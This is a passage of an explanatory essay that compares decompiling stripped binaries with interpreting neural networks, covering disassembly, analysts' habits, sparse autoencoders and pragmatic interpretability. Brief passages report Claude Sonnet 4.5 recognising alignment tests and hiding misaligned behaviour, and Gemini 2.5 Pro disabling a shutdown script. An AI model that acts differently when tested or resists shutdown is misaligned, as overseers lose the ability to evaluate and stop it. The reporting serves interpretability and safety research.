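# Software reverse engineering and which of its methods work on neural networks

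## Compiled programs, trained networks and the comparison between them

Software reverse engineering means finding out what a program does without its source code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run. Vendors usually ship only the binary. Analysts have to start from the instructions when they examine malware, look for security holes in someone else's product, or maintain an old system whose source code has been lost.

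Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies neural networks, have borrowed the term "reverse engineering". A neural network is also a program, in that a computer runs it to turn inputs into outputs, but nobody wrote out its steps. A training procedure adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs were good. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares trying to make sense of those numbers to a programmer trying to turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or reach some other practical goal. That definition could also apply to malware analysis if "network" were replaced with "program". Whether a malware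 analyst's methods also work on neural networks depends on what a binary and a trained network each contain.

### From source code to a stripped binary

In C, a string is a run of bytes that ends in a zero. This function measures its length:

```c
/* Count the characters before the closing zero. */
long text_length(const char *text)
{
    long count = 0;
    while (text[count] != 0)
        count = count + 1;
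    return count;
}
```

The University of Illinois course page *Assembly for mystrlen.c* lists the 24 bytes of machine code for a function that does this job on an ordinary desktop processor. In the listing, rax and rdi are registers, small storage slots inside the processor. A calling convention, a shared rule about where functions put their inputs and results, assigns the string's address to rdi and the answer to rax.

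| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 55, then 48 89 e5 | push, mov | Save and set up a bookkeeping register |
| 48 c7 c0 ff ff ff ff | mov | Put −1 into rax |
| 80 7c 07 01 00 | cmpb | Compare the byte at address rdi + rax + 1 with zero |
| 48 8d 40 01 | lea | Add 1 to rax |
| 75 f5 | jne | If that byte was not zero, jump back to the comparison |
| 5d, then c3 | pop, ret | Restore the bookkeeping register and return |

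The compiled code no longer contains the comment, the names `text` and `count`, or any type declarations. Only the way the comparison uses rdi shows that it holds the address of some characters. The `while` loop has become a backward jump, and the count in rax starts at −1 instead of 0.

For every properly ended string, the 24 bytes of machine code return the same number as the C function. The binary is more definite than the source in one respect that matters to people looking for security holes. If the closing zero is missing, the C language leaves open what happens, whereas the machine code goes on reading whatever bytes come next in memory.

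Optimizing compilers can remove much more. In *When compilers surprise you*, Godbolt (2025) wrote a loop that adds up the whole numbers below a given value *v*. The GCC compiler kept the loop but made it handle two numbers per pass, while clang replaced it with a few arithmetic instructions. Godbolt, who has worked with compilers for more than twenty years, needed several lines of algebra to see that these instructions compute *v*(*v* − 1)/2. They don't show whether the programmer wrote a loop or the formula.

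Different sources can therefore compile to the same binary. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) call compilation many-to-one for this reason in *SoK*, a review of source-code recovery with language models. A C file from LSU has the string-length function in two styles, one that counts with an index and one that advances a pointer and subtracts at the end, and a compiler is free to translate both into the same instructions. In the Illinois listing, the functions `strlen1` and `strlen3` have different names but the same 24 bytes.

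Those names are in the file because nobody has stripped it. Stripping deletes the symbol table, which gives the names and addresses of functions and global variables, and the debugging information, which ties instructions to source lines, variable names and data structures. The processor needs neither. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes stripping as standard practice and gives an example in which labels made from memory addresses replace function names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`. Stripping also removes the record of where one function ends and the next begins. In the Illinois file the second function starts at the byte right after the first one's return instruction, and without the symbol table an analyst has to infer that a new function begins there.

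### The steps of recovery

A decompiler is a tool that works back from the binary to code resembling C. The usual steps, applied to the 24 bytes, are these:

1. Disassembly turns the bytes back into instructions, here eight of them. In a whole file the tool must also decide which bytes are instructions at all and where each function starts.
2. Control-flow analysis finds which instructions can run after which. The function has a set-up, a stretch that can repeat, and an exit, and the backward jump marks the repeating stretch as a loop.
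3. Data-flow analysis finds which values each computed value depends on. The returned number depends on the starting −1 and on how often the loop ran, which in turn depends on the bytes that rdi points to.
4. Type and name recovery asks what kind of thing each value is. The code uses rdi as the address of single bytes, so it is probably a pointer to characters. For names there is no evidence, and the tool makes them up.
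5. Code generation writes the result out in a C-like form.

After disassembly, most decompilers also translate the instructions into an intermediate language that does not depend on the processor. The Illinois page shows why this helps. On an ARM chip, `strlen1` has seven instructions, starts its count at 0 and subtracts 1 at the end, yet the loop is recognizably the same. The final output for the desktop version might look like this:

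```c
long FUN_00000000(char *param_1)
{
    long lVar1 = -1;
    do { lVar1 = lVar1 + 1; } while (param_1[lVar1] != 0);
    return lVar1;
}
```

This decompiled code is correct but a little ugly. *Behavioral Containment* (2026) gives `FUN_0013a1f0` and `param_1` as typical invented names, and notes that the fields of a data structure survive only as fixed memory offsets. Larger functions look worse, with placeholder types such as `undefined4` and many `goto` jumps. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) notes that the placeholders are useful because they show a reader where the analysis failed.

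*A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) sorts 394 studies by the step they work on. Of the 61 on translation into an intermediate language, 58 use no machine learning, while most studies on recovering names and polishing finished output use learned models. These counts measure research effort, not how well the methods work, but the pattern makes sense. A tool can derive control flow from the instructions, whereas a stripped file no longer contains variable names, so somebody has to guess them. The survey also notes that decompilation does not in general recover the original source, only a higher-level program that should behave the same.

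### What a transformer contains

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, a type of network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every text it reads. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those parameters and a particular text.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Elhage and colleagues call the running version of this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in:

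$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \text{layer}(x_{\text{old}})$$

So the stream at any point is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several attention heads that work side by side. For the token at position *i*, a head computes

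$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the stream at position *j*. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are parameters that determine what the head copies and the form in which it writes the copy. The weights $A_{ij}$ are activations, which the head computes anew for each text, and they determine which tokens it copies from.

MLP layers consist of neurons and process each token separately. For each token, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

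Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status. Computer memory lacks this property because instructions refer to each byte by its address.

### Olah's comparison

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, sets out the parallel item by item in a short essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), and calls the parallel "quite a deep analogy". The middle column here adds the string function as an example.

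| Compiled program | In the string function | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | The 24 bytes | Parameters |
| Processor or virtual machine | The desktop chip | Architecture |
| Memory, the program's state | The registers and the string | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | rax, which holds the count | Neuron or feature direction |

In the last row, a feature is a property the network represents, such as "this part of the image contains a car". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the activations, or a particular mixture of neurons. Olah concedes that the term is surprisingly hard to define satisfactorily.

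The essay's main argument starts from the number of possible inputs. There are about 10^240 different strings of 100 characters, if a character can be any nonzero byte. Nobody could understand the string function by trying them all, but its 24 bytes of code determine the output for every one. Images and texts present the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Some researchers avoid it by studying toy networks with few inputs, others by explaining a network's behavior only in the neighborhood of one example. Olah argues that considering only inputs that actually occur would not solve the problem, because realistic images still vary in too many ways, since any object might enter the picture from any side. A network's parameters, like a program's code, are a finite description that covers every input.

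A reader can't understand the statement `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for, so a reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables and then work out what each one holds. A network's parameters are like a program's instructions. Each parameter describes how some earlier activations affect later ones, so a reader needs to know what those activations mean. Olah concludes that splitting the activations into separately understandable pieces is the central task of the field, more basic than finding modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but he describes a program whose memory did not divide into coherent variables as "terrifying".

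In most neural networks, researchers have to work with intermediate values to describe the operations. Transformers with only attention layers are an exception, because their mathematics is simple enough for researchers to describe operations directly in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

The argument is convincing about what success would require, but it does not establish that the required pieces exist. It is also easier to make about 24 bytes than about the hundreds of billions of parameters in the largest models of 2022, which are finite but hardly compact. Olah's answer is that operating systems are also enormous, and people come to understand them. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) guessed that any interesting network is probably harder to work out than the Linux kernel would be for someone who knew nothing about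 it, and added, "I don't know much about reverse engineering normal software". The comparison came from someone who knew networks well and binaries much less well, which is a good reason to examine it practice by practice.

### A binary that never had a source

In the same talk, Olah points out that software developers go from a goal to source code and then to a binary, while training goes straight from a goal to parameters, with "never anything like source code in the middle".

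Andrej Karpathy's earlier essay *Software 2.0* (2017) draws the comparison differently, treating the training data and the architecture as the source code, and training as the compiler that turns them into a binary. This is a fair description of how developers work, because they edit the data when they want the network to behave differently. It is much less helpful for understanding the resulting network. Karpathy grants in the essay that training produces large networks that work well, "but it's very hard to tell how". His *microgpt* (2026) illustrates the problem by fitting everything needed to train and run a small GPT-style model into one Python file that uses no outside libraries. A reader can understand every line of the file and still not know what a given set of trained parameters does.

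An analyst facing a stripped binary knows that it once had source code a person could read, but a network has no such source, so its analyst can't assume that a readable version exists. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). People would do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognized only afterwards. It is encouraging that people could understand the network's algorithm, though a programmer would not have thought to look for it.

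Because an ordinary trained network has no source, researchers also have no reference for checking what they recover from it. People who build decompilers can compile a program whose source they hold, run their tool on the binary and compare the output with the source. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 studies of machine learning in decompilation base their claims on matching recovered items against a reference of this kind. Researchers who want such a reference for a network have to construct an artificial case in which they know the features beforehand.

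### When a practice transfers

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a network as the same three steps: break it into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Almost any method transfers at that level of generality. A stricter test is to examine the object, assumption and check of each practice. The object is what the practice operates on, such as an instruction or a memory location. The assumption is what must be true of that object for the result to be informative. The check is how an analyst would discover that a result is wrong. A practice transfers if all three carry over to networks.

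Nobody can apply a practice to a network if its object has no counterpart there, so nobody is misled. But if the object has a counterpart and the assumption fails, the practice still produces results, and they look just like valid ones.

Reverse engineers habitually read one storage location as one variable. In the string function, for example, they read rax as the count. This assumes that a location holds one kind of thing, at least within a given stretch of code. The clear counterpart in a network is a neuron, which also holds one number at a time. In his essay, Olah observes that most bytes in memory do represent a single thing, partly because programmers find that convenient and partly because processors operate on whole bytes. He suggests that the nonlinear function in a neuron similarly encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Sometimes they do. In his talk, Olah describes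 curve-detecting neurons in an image network, which researchers understood well enough to rebuild the circuit by hand. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

An analyst can check an interpretation of rax by going through all eight instructions and confirming that every use fits. To check an interpretation of a neuron, a researcher can collect inputs that activate it and see whether they have anything in common. This catches mistakes, and it is how researchers discovered polysemantic neurons, but the inputs are only a sample and may miss an unrelated use.

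So the object carries over, as does a weaker form of the check, but the assumption fails too often to be relied on, and the habit does not transfer. Many researchers suspect that superposition causes this failure. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. These researchers have therefore looked for units other than the neuron, often with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features.

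## How analysts work through an unfamiliar program

Analysts rarely read a binary from beginning to end, because most programs contain far more instructions than anyone has time to read. Much of the skill is deciding what to skip. Two research groups have recorded how practitioners make that choice.

### Overview, scanning and experiments

*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 16 reverse engineers who had at least three years' experience. Most look for security holes, and some analyze malware. Each participant picked a program they had recently reverse engineered, reopened the same tools and repeated their steps on a shared screen while the interviewer asked why they took them. The sessions averaged 70 minutes, whereas the original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks. Watching people start on a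 new program would have been more realistic but would have taken far too long. In the repeated sessions, though, participants already knew what they would find and had probably forgotten some of their dead ends.

The work fell into three phases, starting with an overview. Fifteen participants listed the program's text strings and its API calls, which are requests to the operating system or a library and usually keep their names even in a stripped binary. Seven also ran the program to see what it did. One of these seven saw a pop-up about the limits of the free version and searched the disassembled code for the pop-up's text, because he expected the license check to be nearby.

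Next they scanned the functions that looked promising, without reading every line. Once they had a specific question, they ran focused experiments to answer it, then went back to scanning with better questions. For these experiments, 13 of the 16 ran the code under conditions they had chosen, most of them in a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show its memory. Static methods therefore came before dynamic ones. One participant explained that he could not trace such a complex program by eye, but a recording of a run would at least show whether a given piece of code had executed. Nine people sometimes read line by line, mostly when the code was simple or hard to run. The interviewer never saw anyone read more than 50 lines this way.

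Analysts rely on hypotheses and beacons throughout the process. A hypothesis is a guess about the program that the analyst can test, and a beacon is a recognizable feature of the code that suggests one. For example, a call to the C function `strcpy` is a beacon because `strcpy` copies an entire string without checking that there is room for it. An analyst who sees the call may guess that a long input could overwrite neighboring memory, and would then check whether user input of unlimited length can reach it.

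A beacon is a recognizable pattern that suggests what code does before any close reading. One participant, reading a short function in a practice program, noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, which made him think of a deck of cards. Then he saw a variable called `hold` that went from 0 to 4, and "hold" is a poker term. He stopped reading and went back to the calling function.

Analysts can also check their conclusions about a binary strictly when the answer matters. A malware analyst who thought he recognized the Blowfish encryption algorithm ran a public version of Blowfish and the malware on the same file of zeros and compared the results. Another participant wanted to know whether a function could finish without writing to a variable that the program would read afterwards. He followed all four paths through the function and found that the error he was looking for could not happen, because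 two paths wrote to the variable and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit before the read.

### What separated experts from novices

In *RE-Mind* (2022), Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues recorded 16,325 minutes of work by 72 people on two small stripped binaries. Participants had to work out how to make each program print a success message. The first, a server, printed it once three clients had connected. The second, a list-handling program, printed it if the user asked for a check and supplied a sorted list of at least four numbers. Both programs also contained code unrelated to the message.

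The participants worked in a web page that resembled an ordinary disassembler but blurred everything except the basic block under the mouse, so the researchers could time each look at a block. A basic block is a stretch of instructions that always run in sequence, with no jump into or out of the middle. The page had no debugger, decompiler or list of strings.

| Both programs together, except where noted | 33 experts | 39 novices |
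|---|---|---|
| Average time to solve | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks never looked at, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Average number of visits to blocks | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| People who had seen 70% of the blocks after 30% of their time | 36% | 69% |

The time difference is partly a result of how Mantovani and colleagues defined experts. They counted anyone who finished within 172 minutes, the slowest time among participants who said they reverse engineered binaries often or usually. The other rows are more informative, though any habit that saves time would also have helped put people in the expert group.

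Experts skipped more blocks than novices and went back to blocks less often. Their first look at a block lasted about as long as a novice's (1.5 seconds against 1.3, not a statistically significant difference), but they more often got what they needed from it. Some experts worked forward from the start of the program and others backward from the success message, and neither approach was reliably faster. Only novices went through the functions in the order listed.

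The last row shows that the five fastest experts did no initial survey. This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which people began with an overview. But the overview that Votipka and colleagues describe consists largely of listing strings and API calls, and the web page had no list of strings. Blurring also made skimming tedious, and a program with fewer than a hundred blocks hardly needs a survey. Mantovani and colleagues expect overviews to be more common on larger programs.

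### Shortcuts, and the tools that make them possible

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, published his notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in software and hardware reverse engineering. Nanda was surprised to learn that analysts rarely aim to turn a whole program back into source code. Program files run from a few megabytes to hundreds, so analysts want to translate as few instructions as possible. Beginners follow each value from place to place, while experts assume that a shortcut exists, start from an educated guess, and look for just enough evidence to narrow it down.

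Yona's example is finding the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up, which a Windows program can create by calling a function named `MessageBoxA`. The analyst sets a breakpoint, a marker that pauses the program, at every place that creates a pop-up, then types in a wrong number. The breakpoint that triggers shows which call produces the pop-up. The analyst can then follow the call stack, the list of functions waiting for the current one to finish, back to the code that rejected the number, without reading the rest of Photoshop.

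In the notes, Yona treats getting from a binary to readable instructions as the easy part, which it is because of decades of work on tools. Before an analyst looks at anything, programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja automatically run the steps from disassembly to type recovery. This can take hours on a large file. An expert can skim because this analysis has already made the binary easier to read, and because they can quickly check the exact instructions if a guess looks doubtful. Interpretability researchers have nothing as dependable to base their guesses on.

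### Starting from a visible effect in a network

Researchers can also work back from a network's visible effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues start from a wrong answer. The language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their questions, each of which had two possible answers. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

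The researchers then tested several explanations, including the possibility that the model took the wrong answer to be true in a harmful context. They traced the effect to certain attention heads, which attend less to the correct answer when features that respond to harm interact with a feature associated with refusal. When the researchers steered against the refusal feature by pushing the activations away from its direction, accuracy rose to 93%.

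This is much the same procedure as the search for the serial-number check. A network, like a program, has behaviors and parts that contribute to them, so researchers can look for those parts. They can also use the same test, and it is a good one. If they have found the right part, changing it should change the behavior in the way they predict.

The assumption carries over less completely to neural networks. A Photoshop pop-up has to pass through one of a small number of known calls, so setting breakpoints on all of them will catch it. In a transformer, every layer adds to the same residual stream, and the only place an effect must pass through is the output. Networks also show self-repair, in which later parts compensate for a part that a researcher has disabled, so an important component may look unimportant. Yona's analyst also knows what the inputs look like in memory, since images and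 text come in standard formats. Nanda calls this difference a "big disanalogy", because finding out how a network represents things is itself hard work. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues had to use features that a second trained model had extracted. Goal-directed localization does transfer to networks, but a negative result is weaker evidence there than in a binary.

### Guessing what the programmer meant

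Yona also advises analysts to think like the programmer, asking what would be a sensible way to implement the behavior and which of several ways this programmer would have chosen. One participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues used this approach to catch errors in his tools. When his decompiler showed what looked like an infinite loop, he concluded that the decompiler was wrong, because "in programming, no one does anything all that odd".

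Asking what a sensible person would have written does not carry over to neural networks. Developers intend a network as a whole to predict text or classify images, but nobody intended a particular neuron or attention head to do anything. A researcher who asks this question may look for the wrong thing entirely, as the Fourier-based addition network described by Sharkey and colleagues shows.

Knowledge of what training tends to produce could replace knowledge about programmers. Nanda suggests studying small networks in detail, identifying recurring patterns, and then looking for them in large networks. He regards a match as non-rigorous evidence. When he wrote the notes, he thought the field was still mostly building the intuitions that would make educated guesses safe.

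For now, loose guessing is riskier with neural networks than with software. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics identified regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper calls for researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. An untrained network is an obvious comparison. If a method finds an equally convincing mechanism there, the mechanism it found in the trained network is poor evidence of anything the network learned.

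### How much of a network to understand

If reverse engineers rarely decompile a whole program, perhaps interpretability researchers should not try to explain a whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced roughly this view in December 2025, having moved over the previous year from the goal of complete reverse engineering to what it calls "pragmatic interpretability". In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers pick a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on current models that stands in for it, and judge methods by whether they help with that task.

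Their reasons are mostly disappointing results. Superposition makes networks hard to take apart, especially when it spreads a feature across layers. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activations only approximately, and the error shows no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes experiments harder to interpret. The behaviors that researchers now most want to explain involve large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps, and most existing methods handle these badly.

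Partial understanding was enough in one case at Anthropic. Its alignment tests had found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognizing tests. Researchers computed a direction in the model's activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. Features from sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

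Nanda, Engels and colleagues sometimes did not need to look inside the model. To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro would disable a script that was about to shut it down in the middle of a set of math problems, they read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

In his personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues for continuing to seek a full understanding of neural networks. Programmers can look for a bug by adding lines that print values, and they learn a little from each experiment. When they switch to a debugger, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expects a mechanistic understanding of networks to help in the same way, especially when a model's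 outward behavior fits more than one hypothesis, as when it may be scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working, which matters if future systems differ from today's.

Gao cites much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behavior. His team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in the older circuit has 64 channels). However, the team found these circuits in models it had trained to be easy to interpret, so they are weak evidence about ordinary models. Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise.

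A commenter on the essay objects that no human could hold all the detail in a large model. Taking one question at a time would not help much, because a complete answer must show that nothing elsewhere in the network would overturn it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a similar doubt about whether a terabyte-sized model can be compressed into something people can grasp. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are deterministic and built by people, and that biologists persist at a harder job. That is a fair answer to defeatism, but biologists have done much good without a complete account of any organism.

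The two camps are partly answering different questions. To explain why a model gets quiz questions wrong, a researcher needs only the parts that cause the errors. To show that a model contains no hidden deception, a researcher has to rule out every part. Nanda says in his talk that the field had become too fixed on this second aim. The analyst who followed four paths through a function could rule out an error because those were all the paths. Nobody can yet make a complete list like that for a large network, though Gao's program rests on the hope that this will change. Until it does, a goal-directed method can find a problem but can't prove that there is none.

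For now, the largest teams are moving away from trying to fully understand mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which used to aim mainly at such understanding, has shifted toward work that should help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which weakens the simple method that worked on Gemini and makes it more urgent to examine the models' internals.

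Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful about the older goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could study a network's neurons directly and would have something closer to the readable instructions that let Yona's experts take shortcuts.

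## Disassembly and the search for units in a network

Yona's experts can skim a program because a disassembler has already turned its bytes into instructions. This step is hard on ordinary desktop processors because instructions are between 1 and 15 bytes long, nothing in the file marks where one ends, and compilers and programmers sometimes put data in the middle of code. *Datalog Disassembly* (Flores-Montoya and Schulte, 2019) treats the job as deciding, for each address, whether an instruction starts there. Almost any combination of bytes is a valid instruction, so a wrong decision usually produces a different program rather than an error message.

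Researchers who study a network also have to decide where to cut it up, and they have much less to go on.

### Two readings of seven bytes

Suppose a function consists of the bytes `EB 01 E8 31 C0 C3 90`. A linear sweep, the simpler of the two standard algorithms, decodes the first instruction, moves to the byte after it, decodes the next one, and carries on to the end. EB means "jump ahead", and the byte after it gives the distance. E8 means "call a function", and the four bytes after it give the distance to that function. The sweep therefore finds two instructions:

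```
0:  EB 01             jmp   3
2:  E8 31 C0 C3 90    call  (about 1.9 billion bytes back)
```

Recursive descent follows the control flow instead. The jump skips one byte, so the next instruction to run starts at address 3:

```
0:  EB 01    jmp   3
3:  31 C0    xor   eax, eax
5:  C3       ret
```

The register eax is the lower half of rax, and applying `xor` to a number and itself gives zero, so this function returns 0 when it runs. The E8 is a stray byte that never runs, and the 90 at the end is padding.

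In the sweep's output, the jump lands in the middle of the supposed call, which is a sign of an error. Some tools check for this, but the widely used objdump checks only for bytes that form no valid instruction, and there are none here. A sweep that has gone wrong usually returns to the correct instruction boundaries after a few instructions, but by then it has reported some that do not exist.

Recursive descent has trouble with jumps and calls whose destination the program computes while it runs. Compilers often turn a C `switch` statement, for example, into a table of addresses from which the program picks one. No general method can work out every such destination in advance, and the algorithm misses any function reachable only in this way.

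### How much the tools miss

In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly* (2020), Pang, Yu and colleagues read the source code of nine open-source tools and built 3,788 binaries to test them on. Strict recursive descent missed 49.35% of the code on average.

The tools fill these gaps with heuristics, which are rules that usually work but can fail. The most common one searches the unread stretches for byte patterns that often begin a function, such as the `55 48 89 e5` at the start of the Illinois string function. In the tests, this found 17.36% of all functions and raised code coverage by 31.55%. The tool angr also runs a linear sweep over whatever remains, which added about 8%. Ghidra tries addresses that other parts of the program seem to refer to, which added about 4%.

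Each of these guesses can be wrong. Strict recursive descent reported almost no false instructions. When angr used its heuristics, about three quarters of its false instructions came from places it had misidentified as function starts. objdump, which uses a plain linear sweep, found at least 99.9% of the real instructions on average. But in OpenSSL, an encryption library whose hand-written assembly code contains a lot of data, about 15% of the instructions objdump reported were false.

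Pang and colleagues could calculate these percentages because they had compiled the programs themselves. For the Linux binaries, they modified the compilers and the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one file, to record where every instruction, function and jump table went. This record is the ground truth, a set of right answers that does not depend on any disassembler.

Analysts usually have no source code to compile, but they can run the binary. In *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries*, Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues (2025) recorded every instruction the processor executed and looked for it in the disassembler's output. An instruction executed at an address is certainly there. The method can't judge code that never ran, and the standard workloads reached only 47.5% of the programs' code on average. It still exposed errors in angr, Ghidra, radare2 and IDA, and none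 of the four was best on every binary.

As a third check, Flores-Montoya and Schulte disassembled programs, inserted instructions that do nothing so that all the addresses shifted, reassembled the result, and ran the programs' own test suites. A disassembler that has mistaken an address for an ordinary number is likely to fail this test, because the number will now point to the wrong place.

### Networks and their compiled versions

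A researcher who has a network's files does not need to disassemble them. The files list every parameter matrix with its dimensions, and the accompanying code gives the order in which to multiply them, so there is no risk of mistaking data for an operation.

The exception is a network that somebody has compiled. Developers who want a network to run fast on a phone or other small device can use a deep learning compiler such as TVM or GLOW, which turns the whole model into an executable. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, built a decompiler for these files. It works in four steps:

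1. Ghidra extracts the functions, each of which carries out an operation such as a convolution, or several operations that the compiler has merged.
2. The language model GPT-4o reads the decompiled code and identifies the operation, often from a short list that the sizes of the inputs and outputs have already narrowed down.
3. The tool recovers each operation's settings. If the code keeps multiplying by 0.020408, for example, which is 1/49, the network is averaging over squares of 7 by 7.
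4. The tool runs the program and notes which memory addresses each function reads and writes. Matching these addresses shows how the operations connect, and the tool copies the weights out of memory.

The team tried this on 96 executables made from 12 models. For the 88 that stored their weights at ordinary precision, they recovered nearly identical models after correcting a few errors. The other eight used quantization, which stores weights as coarser numbers to save memory. For those eight, the recovered model's top answer matched the executable's 72% of the time.

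A single run with any input was enough, because every input passes through the whole of these networks. The run therefore leaves none of the gaps that made strict recursive descent miss half the code. Such gaps could return in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. All this work gives the analyst an architecture and a set of weights, which an interpretability researcher has from the start.

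### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

Instructions are also convenient units for reading a program, because each does one small thing that the processor's manual defines. A network's operations are just as well defined but far too big to be convenient units. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a normal size for a small language model, contains more than two million numbers. Knowing that the model multiplies by this matrix doesn't explain how it handles a sentence, so researchers have to divide the operations further.

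Neurons are the obvious candidate for units because the architecture already separates them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, a fairly small model. The main objection is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers usually attribute to superposition. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons can give explanations as compact as those from the main alternative. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads also respond to several unrelated things, and they think whole layers are too coarse.

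That main alternative is the sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector of activations *x* with *n* numbers, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder on the left turns *x* into a longer list *f*(*x*) of *m* numbers. Researchers call each number a latent, to distinguish it from the feature it may correspond to. The function σ keeps latents from being negative and makes most of them zero. The decoder on the right then computes $\hat{x}$, an approximation of *x*. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the nonzero latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant vector.

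Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimize a loss, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in this general form (leaving out an extra term that some versions use to revive inactive latents):

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using too many latents, often the sum of their activations. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest latents for each input. After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a latent and try to work out what they have in common.

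Researchers who believe in superposition turned to autoencoders because they can find more directions than the activations have dimensions, which principal component analysis and similar older methods can't. But an autoencoder's latents depend on the text used to train it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. They also point out that an autoencoder describes activations and not the mechanisms that compute them. Olah compares the activations to a program's memory and the mechanisms to the program itself, which an autoencoder doesn't divide into parts.

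### Transcoders

A transcoder uses nearly the same formula for a different task. It receives the input *x* of an MLP layer and has to predict the layer's output *y*:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

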